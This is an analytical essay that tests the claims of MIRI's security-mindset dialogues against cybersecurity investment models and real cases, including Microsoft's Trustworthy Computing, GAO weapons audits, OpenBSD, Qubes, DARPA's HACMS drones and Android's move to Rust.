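*The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2016 survey by Farrow and Szanton similarly concluded that the form of the breach function is an empirical question, and that many candidates break the 37% limit. The paper also reports that if a breach's harm to outsiders is at least 172% of the firm's own expected loss, the most that society should want spent can exceed 100% of the firm's loss. Amber worries mainly about outsiders, the people in poor countries who would use the drones, so Mr. Topaz's own budget is a poor guide to the value of helping him.

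### Spending when the curve really is an S

Gordon and Loeb's third condition rules out Coral's curve. It requires each extra dollar of security spending to reduce the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, but on the lower half of a logistic curve, each step of improvement raises the chance of success by a growing amount. In 2006, Kjell Hausken dropped that condition and worked out the best level of spending for breach functions of several shapes, including a logistic one.

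Using the logistic function, Hausken found that a firm should spend nothing when vulnerability is low. At some intermediate vulnerability, the best amount jumps from zero to a substantial sum, then keeps growing as vulnerability rises, though more and more slowly. The jump occurs because small investments fall on the flat part of the curve, where they have little effect, so the firm should either spend enough to get past that part or spend nothing.

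Zero spending is the advice for systems with low vulnerability, which are already fairly safe, so it doesn't support Coral. Mr. Topaz's drones are as vulnerable as a system can be, and under Hausken's logistic function they would be in the range where the firm should spend the most. The advice closest to Coral's comes from Gordon and Loeb's power function, which has no S-shape.

An S-shaped curve can also support advice very different from Coral's. If every system faces the same slow start, and its vulnerability determines only how much there is to save, then the most vulnerable system offers the largest reward for the same effort. Coral instead thinks a worse project starts further back along the curve and has further to go. Both views assume a logistic curve, so the curve's shape alone doesn't show which is right.

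Even in Coral's picture, the curve alone is weak support for giving up. Suppose Amber can buy as many rounds of help as she likes, all at the same price, and each round multiplies the project's odds of success by five. If the project starts at one in a million, one round raises its chance by four in a million, so buying just that round makes sense only if secure drones are worth at least 250,000 times its price. But ten rounds would raise the chance to roughly 91%. If the drones are worth more than the price of about eleven rounds, her best plan is to buy ten or so. If they are worth less, she should buy nothing.

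The same calculation for the project at 15% gives a break-even value of about three rounds. So if help doesn't run out, the hopeless project needs stakes only about four times as high as the promising one before it deserves help. Coral's advice depends heavily on help being limited. Mr. Topaz will listen to only a few tips, and she thinks a second round would go no better than the first because of the law of continued failure. For a project that would accept ten rounds, the logistic curve supports doing the whole job rather than stopping after one round.

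### Attackers who give up, and newer models

In all of these models, the attacker is a fixed hazard. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) instead models the attacker as a second decision maker. The defender spends first. The attacker sees the result, then pays for each attempt and stops when further attempts are no longer worth the money.

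In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, each attempt on the unimproved system has a 75% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack is worth ten times the cost of an attempt. The defender's spending lowers that chance according to the first of Gordon and Loeb's families. By these formulas, the system's chance of surviving the attacker's best effort is 7% with no spending, 21% after one unit, 35% after two and 48% after three. Each unit adds 13 or 14 points until, at just under seven units, the attacker gives up and the chance reaches 100%. Ebel and Mitra call this amount of spending the price of deterrence.

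That is nearly a straight line with no flat bottom, so Amber's habit of counting in percentage points would work well here, though a project at 7% is in much better shape than one at one in a million. The result also depends on an attacker who weighs the resources each attempt would take. Drone thieves presumably do, but Coral's "internal optimization pressures" are different, because a system whose own search is the source of the danger needn't give up resources for each attempt, and there may be no level of difficulty at which it stops.

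Ebel and Mitra also find that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends, and that the best amount to spend can change abruptly as the starting vulnerability changes. Hausken derived such jumps from an S-shaped breach function, but Ebel and Mitra find that they can also occur with ordinary diminishing returns when the attacker can respond. An abrupt change in the best amount to spend therefore isn't evidence for a logistic curve.

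The economic model has since become more realistic while keeping its basic shape. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) let attacks arrive in bursts, with each attack temporarily making others more likely. Security wears out as technology ages, and the organisation can adjust its spending after every attack. They find that responding to the bursts works better than following a fixed plan. But their breach function still has falling returns throughout, and they use both families of breach functions from 2002. Their model also doesn't include the all-or-nothing success that Coral describes, because the organisation survives each breach and loses only some money, so a small reduction in the chance of a breach is worth something every time an attack comes.

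One recent breach function does contain Coral's curve. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys AI to an extent α and spends d on defence, with a breach probability of

α^β/(α^β + d).

The exponent β sets how fast the firm's exposure to attack grows with deployment. If β is 2, for example, doubling deployment quadruples the odds of a breach. In the paper's analysis, when β is above 1, the best level of defence does not increase enough to offset the added exposure, so the chance of a breach rises as the firm deploys more AI.

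The formula implies that the odds of staying secure are d to α^β. Multiplying the defence budget d by five therefore multiplies the odds by five from any starting point, as Coral would expect. The probability follows a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. When plotted against dollars, the curve is not S-shaped, because each extra dollar raises the probability by less than the one before.

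This matters for a project that has barely started work on security, since multiplying a very small budget is cheap. Suppose Mr. Topaz spends $1,000 on security and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. By this formula, the fivefold improvement would cost him another $4,000. Amber's ten percentage points would require a budget of about $111 million, which is slightly more than his company has raised.

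## Why the argument places a project at the bottom

Coral has to judge where a project sits on the logistic curve from other evidence, because the curve itself doesn't show this. She gives Mr. Topaz about a one-in-a-million chance of success without having examined his drones or code, based on Amber's description of him and her own beliefs about companies in general. She thinks that few people have security mindset, that leaders who lack it can't recognise it in others, that advisers without authority lose their arguments, and that investors reward whatever looks secure. If she is right about most organisations, a partly competent project may be low on the curve too.

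### A rare skill, and perhaps a teachable one

In MIRI's dialogue, Amber objects that Mr. Topaz can't be stupid, because he has made real advances in drone technology. Coral answers that security mindset seems to be a separate talent from general intelligence and even from programming ability, and that no level of genius guarantees even ordinary paranoia. As evidence, she points to the Internet, which she thinks would be far more secure if every clever programmer had this talent.

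The Internet could also be insecure because companies have little reason to secure it. John_Maxwell, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's first dialogue, described two former employers. One had suffered a major breach of user data and hired expensive consultants to review its code, but it set up no security team and skipped a basic step that would have prevented the same kind of vulnerability. The other had a security team, but an attack on its site still succeeded because an engineer had used the ordinary print function on a web page instead of the version that makes text safe to display, and nobody had searched the code for that mistake.

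Preventing either failure would have taken diligence rather than rare talent. John_Maxwell blames incentives, since nobody wins a promotion for quietly preventing an attack and people probably don't lose their jobs for enabling one. If that is the main cause, legal liability or higher stakes could improve security without more talented people. Coral could still cite the first employer as an example of her law of continued failure, because it learned little even from a breach.

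John_Maxwell had also taken a computer security class in which the exam scores formed a single peak. If people either had the ability or lacked it, one might expect two peaks. The single peak is weak evidence against Coral, because it comes from one class and the exam may have tested knowledge of familiar attacks more than the habit of questioning assumptions. A talent that one student in a hundred has also wouldn't produce a visible second peak. The scores fit John_Maxwell's guess that ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill lie on a continuum, but they don't show that many people are far along it, since height also has a single peak and very tall people are rare.

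Whether Mr. Topaz could learn the skill matters more to Amber. Schneier considers security mindset much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, but he wrote this in an essay about a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it. He adds that anyone can exercise the mindset by looking at the world as an attacker would. *Practicing your security mindset*, a Carleton College assignment based on Schneier's writing, gives students marks for posting two observations of their own during the term. Such courses are evidence that teachers think practice helps, but not of how much students improve. Spotting ways to cheat a system also mostly exercises ordinary paranoia, and Coral thinks a novel system needs more than that.

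In a comment on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's second dialogue, John_Maxwell used Yudkowsky's own history to challenge the idea that security mindset is an inborn talent. He said MIRI began as an organisation for building self-improving AI without regard for safety, so Yudkowsky, its co-founder, either lacks security mindset or acquired it later. A third possibility is that Yudkowsky always had the talent but hadn't yet applied it to AI. Another commenter, who had discussed the piece with Yudkowsky before it was published, agreed that it gave little evidence that people often can't learn the skill. According to this commenter, Yudkowsky wanted to present a hypothesis and say what he currently believed, without defending it in detail. That is reasonable in a dialogue, but an undefended hypothesis can't support odds of a million to one.

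### Whether a leader can recognise the skill

Coral doubts that a leader who lacks security skill can make up for it by hiring an expert, as leaders usually can with other skills. She cites what she calls the Design Paradox of Paul Graham, an essayist and programmer who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator. As Coral tells it, most heads of big companies lack the taste to tell who else has taste, so Samsung couldn't hire another Steve Jobs and would end up with a man in a suit who was good at imitating him. She worries that an ordinary paranoid looking for a security expert would make the same mistake.

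In *Great Hackers*, Graham (2004) uses the paradox to explain why American cars are ugly. Managers without taste can't judge a designer from a portfolio, and awards and past jobs depend mostly on fashion and connections. Graham thinks managers who can't program have a similar problem with programmers. But he admits that even good programmers can't recognise each other at first. Graham took Trevor Blackwell for a complete idiot when they met, and only later came to consider him a great programmer. He concludes that you can judge a programmer only by working with them on something.

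This makes the hiring problem worse than Coral describes, since even an expert would struggle to pick the right person from interviews. It also casts some doubt on her quick judgement of a man she has never met. She might reply that a single foolish remark can reveal that someone lacks the skill, while establishing that someone has it takes much longer.

Elsewhere, Graham writes that people's confidence in their ability to recognise good design doesn't show whether they can, and that time is the only external test of a design. Security can be tested faster, because somebody can try to break in. Even a leader who can't judge a design can understand that a stranger has emptied a drone's account. Several commenters on MIRI's second dialogue wanted Mr. Topaz to use this test, and one suggested offering $10 million for each hole that people could demonstrate.

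Another commenter objected that real companies often refuse to pay for flaws that don't look serious to the person in charge. The test is also better at exposing bad designs than at confirming good ones, since a bad design can go a month without a break-in. If the first serious failure can't be undone, as some people fear with advanced AI, a leader who waits for one will learn too late that the design was bad.

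One of the same commenters described how a large maker of medical equipment worked around the paradox. When the company decided that security had become important, it put a developer who had moved into management in charge of it. He hired consultants, took courses and went to hacker conferences, and after some years he could judge the consultants' work and hire real professionals. The commenter rates the result only as "OK", and warns that if every company tried this at once, the newcomers would end up talking mainly to each other. Still, the company developed the ability to recognise security skill without having it at the start, though this required several years and products that could stay on the market in the meantime.

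Coral also allows a shortcut, which is that Amber could back a project whose leader Bruce Schneier personally vouches for. The paradox is much less of an obstacle to people who know whose judgement to trust.

### Advisers and investors

Even if Amber's investors found a real expert and persuaded Mr. Topaz to appoint her as an adviser, Coral would still expect the project to fail. She compares an adviser's job to building a house while touching the bricks only with tweezers. The adviser has to win an argument for everything she wants, even something as basic as not having every service switched on by default. Coral guesses that the expert needs to be at least a cofounder whom the other founders personally trust, though she grants that corporate politics is slightly outside her field.

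The commenter who described the medical equipment company knew of a second big company that had approached security the same way. After some years, its security staff grew tired of having so little political influence and quit to work in security elsewhere. This is what Coral predicts, though two second-hand stories can't show how often it happens. The commenter mentions no such struggle at the medical equipment company, which had itself decided that security mattered.

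Coral expects investors to make things worse. She thinks that if Amber asks her friends in venture capital to fund a safer rival, they will pick someone who looks sober and boasts that his system rejects more than nine thousand common passwords. Investors also have a commercial reason to prefer a careless project, because security slows development. Coral estimates that it adds at least two years or 50%, whichever is less, to the development time of a novel system, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound.

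Coral's evidence about investors comes from websites that require passwords to mix capital letters, small letters and digits. This rule steers users towards "Password1!" and away from a string of unrelated ordinary words, which is easier to remember and harder to guess. She says the inconvenience impresses customers and investors, and evidently nobody near the chief executive had both the knowledge and the standing to point out that the rule was embarrassing.

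There are more ordinary explanations for the rule. John_Maxwell points out that a program can check for digits and symbols much more easily than it can measure how hard a password is to guess, and that the rule is probably meant for customers who would otherwise choose "password". Measuring this is difficult, John_Maxwell explains in a later comment, because a website receives only the password and can't check how the user chose it. For example, software that picks a password at random from all strings of six to twenty letters and digits might by chance pick ten a's in a row.

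The more serious objection is that the stakes differ. A typical website loses little when somebody guesses a customer's password, so a bad password rule shows how firms behave when they have little to lose. A company whose drones carry money has far more reason to care about security. To draw a conclusion about Mr. Topaz from the websites, Coral has to assume that firms don't get better at security when it matters more to their business, and password rules can't show that.

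John_Maxwell also offers PayPal, the online payments company, as a counterexample. Its founders did not know at first that fraud would be a problem, yet the company succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud. This is decent evidence that people can acquire the skill after launch when their business depends on it, and that leaders who start out uninterested in security can change.

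But PayPal could learn from its losses because it survived them, and people cite it for the same reason. They are less likely to cite a payments company that fraud bankrupted in its first year. Mr. Topaz has no money set aside to reimburse every customer after a bad day, so the first failure he could learn from might end his project. PayPal's history therefore suggests that Coral is too pessimistic about people, but it is weaker evidence about projects that have to succeed at the first attempt.

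### The same reasons outside the fiction

Yudkowsky set out comparable requirements for real AI projects in a document that he drafted in 2017, the year of the dialogues. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, asks what a project would need before anyone could trust it to build AGI. Rob Bensinger, who published the draft with Yudkowsky's agreement, explained that some of MIRI's staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed to produce a revised version they were happy with. The six dimensions are:

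- **Trustworthy command.** The people who control the project and its technology can be relied on to use it well.
- **Research closure.** The project can keep dangerous results to itself.
- **Strong operational security.** Outsiders can't steal its work.
- **Commitment to the common good.** The project is not for the private benefit of its owners.
- **Alignment mindset.** This is security mindset applied to alignment.
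- **Requisite resource levels.** The project has enough money, people and computing power to compete.

Yudkowsky describes several levels on each dimension, from "token" through "improving" to "adequate" and beyond. At the token level of operational security, random people can't wander through the building. At the improving level, your little brother can't steal the work, and at the adequate level, a major government can't quietly steal it without an unusual effort.

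To reach the adequate level of alignment mindset, a project needs a technical lead who has full security mindset and practically unlimited political capital inside the organisation. This requirement applies Coral's point about the powerless adviser to an AI laboratory. A partly competent project would rank above Mr. Topaz's on these levels but still not be good enough.

If a project must be adequate in every respect, moderate odds on each can combine into very long odds overall. Suppose a project has a one-in-ten chance of being adequate on each of the six dimensions, and that these chances are independent (the calculation isn't Yudkowsky's). Its chance of being adequate on all of them is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If an outsider's help raises one of the six chances from 10% to 50%, the total rises to five in a million. Both totals match Coral's figures for Mr. Topaz.

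Independence is a poor assumption here, though. A leader who takes alignment seriously is more likely to take theft seriously too, and someone with enough authority could improve several dimensions at once. If the six requirements were always met or missed together, the project's chance of success would be 10%. The placement at the bottom depends heavily on how correlated the requirements are, as it did in the model that counted fatal flaws.

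MIRI was less gloomy than Coral at the time. In the comments on Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger quotes a strategy summary that MIRI shared in 2017. It lists nearly the same requirements and adds that an adequate project would need a large enough lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all of the conditions, but it saw "various ways that projects could reach this threshold", whereas Coral sees no way for Mr. Topaz to reach the threshold for his project. The later record of AI companies is a better test of these expectations than the dialogue.

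### Microsoft after 2002

In 2001, Microsoft was a large, partly competent project with a bad reputation for security. It employed specialists who knew what was wrong, but its products kept failing, and in July the Code Red worm spread through its server software. In December, one of those specialists, Michael Howard, met Bill Gates for two hours to explain security vulnerabilities and gave him a copy of a new book, *Writing Secure Code*. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates emailed him the following Monday to say he had read the book and loved it.

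On 15 January 2002 Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, sent the whole company a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" its highest priority. When employees had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they were to choose security. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide that cites The New York Times, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

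Outsiders had reason to be cautious. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), an essay from the week after the memo, pointed out that progress towards trustworthy software is much harder to measure than progress on speed or features. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003), Microsoft had spent a year and $200 million on the initiative when another worm, SQL Slammer, attacked its database software.

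Two years after the memo, Microsoft published some encouraging counts of its security bulletins, the notices in which it announces flaws and their fixes:

| Product | Comparison | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days of each on the market, "critical" or "important" bulletins only | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after its third service pack | 13 | 3 |
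| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after its third service pack | 7 | 1 |

The new version of Microsoft's web server, IIS 6, had gone nearly a year without a single bulletin.

These figures are Microsoft's own, and bulletins are an imperfect measure of security. In Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003), a security expert named Cooper warns that Microsoft also fixed some flaws without documenting them. Microsoft's yearly total had already fallen from 100 bulletins in 2000 to 60 in 2001, before the memo, and then rose to 72 in 2002, so other factors also affect it. The two service-pack comparisons may show improvement partly because people had already found the easier flaws. But three products improved by a factor of four or more, and the Windows figures compare two new releases over the same length of time, so Microsoft's software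 probably did become considerably more secure.

The improvement looks very different if success is all-or-nothing. Suppose Windows succeeds only if no serious flaw comes to light for 320 days, and that such flaws are independent. With an average of nine flaws over that period, its chance of success would be e^(−9), or about one in 8,000. With an average of 40, the chance would be some 30 trillion times smaller, but Coral would round both to 0.0%. If flaws cluster in the way that produces her logistic curve, cutting the average from 40 to nine would raise the chance from 2.4% to 10%. Under either model, customers had far fewer flaws to worry about.

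The case counts against Coral's view of leaders. An adviser with a two-hour slot and a book helped persuade the company's most powerful person, who changed its priorities within weeks. The memo also dealt with the problem of the powerless adviser. A former Microsoft employee, writing in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), recalls that it gave people who stood up for customers' security more leverage than their counterparts elsewhere, who were still having arguments that the memo had settled at Microsoft in 2002. On this account, Coral is right that authority is important, but a clear order from the top can give it to people who aren't cofounders.

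But Gates was in a much better position than Mr. Topaz. His products had already failed in public, which supported Howard's argument. Microsoft was rich enough to take thousands of programmers off their normal work, and it could fail repeatedly and still release another version. Mr. Topaz has had no such failure yet and worries that a competitor will beat him to market. Microsoft's example shows that a leader can change course after damaging failures, but Amber needs Mr. Topaz to change course before one.

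Microsoft's anniversary statement, *Trustworthy Computing at 10*, credits Gates's directive with changing the company's culture in ways that "still" resonated a decade later. But twelve years after that statement, the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government's panel for investigating major computer security incidents, found Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul.

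In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. They forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and hadn't finished a system to replace them automatically. A separate flaw let this key, which was for consumer accounts, also open government and business mail. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and nine months later Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

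The Cyber Safety Review Board thought any one of Microsoft's failings might be understandable alone, but that together they pointed to a culture that gave security too little priority. It quoted Gates's memo and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos".

It is hard to say when the drift began. Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys came 19 years after the memo, but the Board also criticises the company for not rebuilding its older login systems after attacks on other technology companies in 2009 and 2011, when the reform was supposedly still in force. The memo's influence may have faded, or may never have fully reached that part of the company.

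Other cloud providers did learn from the 2009 attacks. Google, one of the victims, reworked its login system so that, as far as possible, it issues each credential with a unique identifier and keeps a record of it. Like the hashed password file, this design change makes the system less dependent on an attacker never obtaining a secret. Organisations can evidently learn from a breach, sometimes even from another organisation's, although Microsoft had the same warning and learned less from it.

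The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors take charge of the security culture themselves and consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved. Gates had given the company much the same instruction 22 years earlier. A leader's change of mind can evidently do a lot of good, but at Microsoft someone had to make the case again.

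## Whether security can be added late or in parts

Suppose Mr. Topaz did change his mind, as Gates had. His company would already have a prototype, and somebody would have to make it secure. In MIRI's dialogue, Amber expects this to be quick. She imagines an operating system that lets anyone in, and supposes that programmers could fix it in a couple of days by making every service on the Internet ask for a password. Coral disagrees strongly, and makes three claims about engineering:

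1. Nobody can bolt security onto software as an afterthought.
2. Everything exposed to an attacker has to be robust, and so does everything those parts interact with, and everything that those interact with in turn.
3. Secure development takes longer. For a novel project, Coral expects at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less.

If all three claims are true, help that arrives late or covers only part of the system will multiply the odds of success by very little, as Coral's argument assumes. If engineers can secure an existing system piece by piece, a partly competent project can move up the curve. These claims are much easier to check than odds of a million to one, because engineers have tried to secure real systems in these ways.

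### Weapons designed without security in mind

The US Department of Defense has a great deal of security to add late. In 2018 it planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on weapon systems, and nearly every function of those weapons depended on computers. Yet officials and outside experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the people buying the weapons had paid little attention to cybersecurity until around 2014. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO read reports of tests in which military teams tried to hack selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, mostly late in the weapons' development.

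Nearly every major programme the department tested in those years had flaws that put its mission at risk. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

The department sorts attackers into four levels: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. The testers mostly imitated the first three and typically had a few days to a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined enemy could spend years on the same weapon.

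Programmes were also slow to repair flaws they knew about. One team discovered that a programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution but hadn't put it in place because of a contractor's error. Another programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch on such a complex system could take months.

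GAO concluded that adding security late is harder and more expensive than designing it in. This supports Coral, but it is a weaker claim than hers. The 19 unfixed flaws are better evidence that the programme neglected them than that they were impossible to fix, since it apparently knew how to fix them.

The Defense Department has tried harder since. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019), an article on the government technology news site MeriTalk, describes a report by the Pentagon's testing office that drew on 50 cybersecurity tests with military commands and services and nearly 70 of the office's own events. According to the article, the teams playing the attackers were finding the department's networks harder to breach, but the office estimated that the defences weren't improving faster than real adversaries' abilities.

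GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were doing more security testing during development, but three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them. GAO recommended that the Navy write guidance on such requirements, and in May 2026 the Navy expected to finish it by the end of fiscal year 2028.

More recent figures are no better. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2026 reports that fewer major programmes than the year before had completed security assessments ahead of key events. On a fast track meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years, only four of 19 programmes had done, or planned to do, the recommended assessments before their next stage, compared with three of 12 a year earlier. The testing office also lost many of its civilian staff in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*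 (2026) found that this had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list.

These later reports cover tests, staff and contract terms rather than break-ins, so they don't show whether the weapons have become harder to attack. They fit Coral's law of continued failure fairly well, because an organisation with ample warning still did much of the work late or not at all. They are weaker evidence on the engineering question of whether a thorough late repair works, because answering it requires looking at people who attempted one.

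### How quickly old flaws disappear

Coral's main example of security done properly is OpenBSD, a free operating system. She says it can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because its developers can't review that much code with the care they insist on. But those developers started in 1996 from a copy of an existing system, NetBSD, which they tried to repair by searching it extensively for flaws.

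In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter measured how fast the remaining flaws disappeared. They started with the May 1998 version, the first stable release for which the developers had documented flaws consistently. They then collected the flaws reported over the next seven and a half years and traced each to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the 1998 version.

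People found 39 of these old flaws in the first two and a half years of the study, 33 in the next two and a half and 15 in the last two and a half. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. The old code doesn't seem to have been unusually bad. It contained 62% of the flaws, but code unchanged since 1998 also made up at least 61% of the final version.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla had earlier looked for such a decline in other software and couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they do, there is little point in removing flaws one at a time. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because its developers cared so much about security, and a lack of progress there would have been a bad sign for other projects.

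The data come from public reports by anyone who happened to look, so the study doesn't involve a particular kind of attacker. It also can't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline could be due to fading interest. On the other hand, the counts leave out improvements that made flaws less harmful without removing them, such as placing data at random locations in memory so that attackers can't predict where it is.

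Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 2020. They counted 263 flaws by then and found that OpenBSD was still becoming more secure. The web browser Firefox was too, but it had almost ten times as many flaws for its size. Current developers didn't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, which suggests that much of the improvement came from removing old mistakes.

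OpenBSD is evidence against a literal reading of Coral's first claim, because its developers made an ordinary system considerably more secure. It also shows how slow adding security can be. After seven years of work by people who put security first, old flaws were still turning up several times a year. If all of them were fatal and success were all-or-nothing, the flaw-count model would still place OpenBSD near the bottom of the curve.

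According to Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in widely used open-source software.

Coral might accept OpenBSD as a success without changing her advice. She says that a secure operating system needs a special project devoted to security, and OpenBSD was one. Its developers could drop features and take their time, whereas Mr. Topaz wants to do neither.

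### Trusting fewer parts

Coral's second claim is that a weak part endangers everything connected to it. GAO's examples support this well. One weapon system restricted what each user could do but didn't encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password in them and log in with it. In 2013, hackers stole the details of 41 million customers from the American retailer Target after first getting in through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor. The payment system wasn't directly connected to the Internet, but it shared a network with a system that the hackers could reach.

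Target could have made its heating contractor's software as secure as its payment system, which Coral's rule seems to require, or kept the two on separate networks. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Engineers can redesign a system so that fewer parts need to be trustworthy, instead of making every part trustworthy as Coral wants.

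Isolating a system's parts can greatly raise the chance that the system is secure. Suppose it has ten parts, each with an average of two fatal flaws. If every part has to be free of flaws, the flaw-count model puts that chance at e^(−20), or about two in a billion. If the designers can isolate the parts so that only one has to be free of flaws, the chance rises to e^(−2), or about 14%.

Qubes, a desktop operating system, relies on this idea. It runs different activities in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same hardware. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. A user might open strange email attachments in one virtual machine and do their banking in another. A malicious attachment can compromise the first machine, but it would have to get past the hypervisor to reach the bank account.

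In the comments on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's second dialogue, John_Maxwell used Qubes to argue that Coral was wrong. He wrote that, to a first approximation, Qubes replaces the need for a perfect operating system with the need for a perfect hypervisor. Another commenter replied that a secure hypervisor doesn't make the whole system secure.

A third commenter, who admired Qubes, thought it did exactly what Coral recommends. Security was one of its main goals from the start, and brilliant security people ran the project with unlimited authority. They accepted limits on graphics, speed and ease of use, and the commenter believed they had documented these before writing any code. John_Maxwell agreed that this supported Coral's view of how such a project has to begin.

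The third commenter also listed limits of Qubes. A program in one virtual machine may be able to learn secrets from another by timing operations. People sometimes find flaws in the hypervisor. If a flaw is in the program that handles the valuable data, isolating that program doesn't protect the data.

So Qubes is good evidence against Coral's claim that every part must be robust, but also for her view of who should lead. The same commenter offered Apple's iPhone software as an exception to the second point, because it had become far more secure than the commenter expected even though Apple tends to favour the user interface over security when the two conflict.

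Isolation would only partly help Mr. Topaz. His engineers could separate the drone's camera from its payment system, so that a hacked camera couldn't spend money. But the pricing software has to deal with strangers and decide how much to pay them. A seller who works out how to fool it can take the drone's money without crossing any barrier between parts.

### Rebuilding real drones

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested these ideas on real drones. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme began in 2012 with existing vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Hartnett (2016), in Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, reports that at the start professional hackers could have taken over the helicopter about as easily as someone's home Wi-Fi.

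The engineers didn't rewrite everything. They built on seL4, a small operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification says. The kernel can divide a computer into partitions and control which of them may communicate. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe how the engineers converted the helicopter's mission computer in stages:

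1. They put the existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine running on seL4.
2. They split it between several virtual machines, so that trouble in one wouldn't spread.
3. They moved the most important components out of the virtual machines to run directly on the kernel.

DARPA then gave the hackers six weeks to attack the new design. They had much better access than a real enemy could expect, including control of a partition that ran less critical functions such as the camera. They couldn't break out of that partition or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

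This is strong evidence against Coral's first two claims. The engineers added security to a machine that somebody else had designed without it, and left some of the software as insecure as before. The attackers were skilled and had inside access, so this was a much harder test than most of GAO's weapons had faced. But the test lasted only six weeks, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed.

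HACMS is less encouraging for a project like Mr. Topaz's. DARPA hired some of the world's leading experts, and the engineers had permission to restructure the computer. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, also attribute recent progress in verified software partly to writing code and its proofs together instead of trying to verify existing code. Even in this successful case, designing security in from the start was easier than adding it later.

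### How much longer secure development takes

Coral's third claim is that a secure project takes at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than a careless one with the same tools, people and resources. The 50% figure applies to careless projects of up to four years. A careless two-year project would take at least three years if done securely, and a six-year project at least eight.

Amber suggests that good security practices might make a team's work so much cleaner that the team finishes first. Coral gives two reasons to doubt this. Checking code takes time that a careless team doesn't spend. And if somebody invents a fast way to work carefully, a competitor can leave out the care and work faster still.

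For most of the history of machine-checked proofs, the extra time was far more than 50%. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, took about three person-years, which is still more than most commercial projects could afford.

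Google's experience with its Android phone software is different. Many serious flaws in Android came from memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. C and C++ allow such errors, while Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them by rejecting unsafe code before it runs. Google began writing much of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old code in place.

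In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It explained that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. A project can therefore improve quickly just by changing how it writes new code. Ozment and Schechter's results for OpenBSD fit the claim about old code, since the old flaws there became rarer with age.

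Google's *Rust in Android* (2025) put the share below 20%. It also reported that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google estimated that Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line.

For one important class of flaws, the safer method also seems to be faster, as Amber had hoped. Coral could object that a careless team could use Rust too, but the compiler does the checking, so that team might have few precautions left to skip. It could switch the checks off in places or go back to C++, but Google's figures suggest that going back would slow it down.

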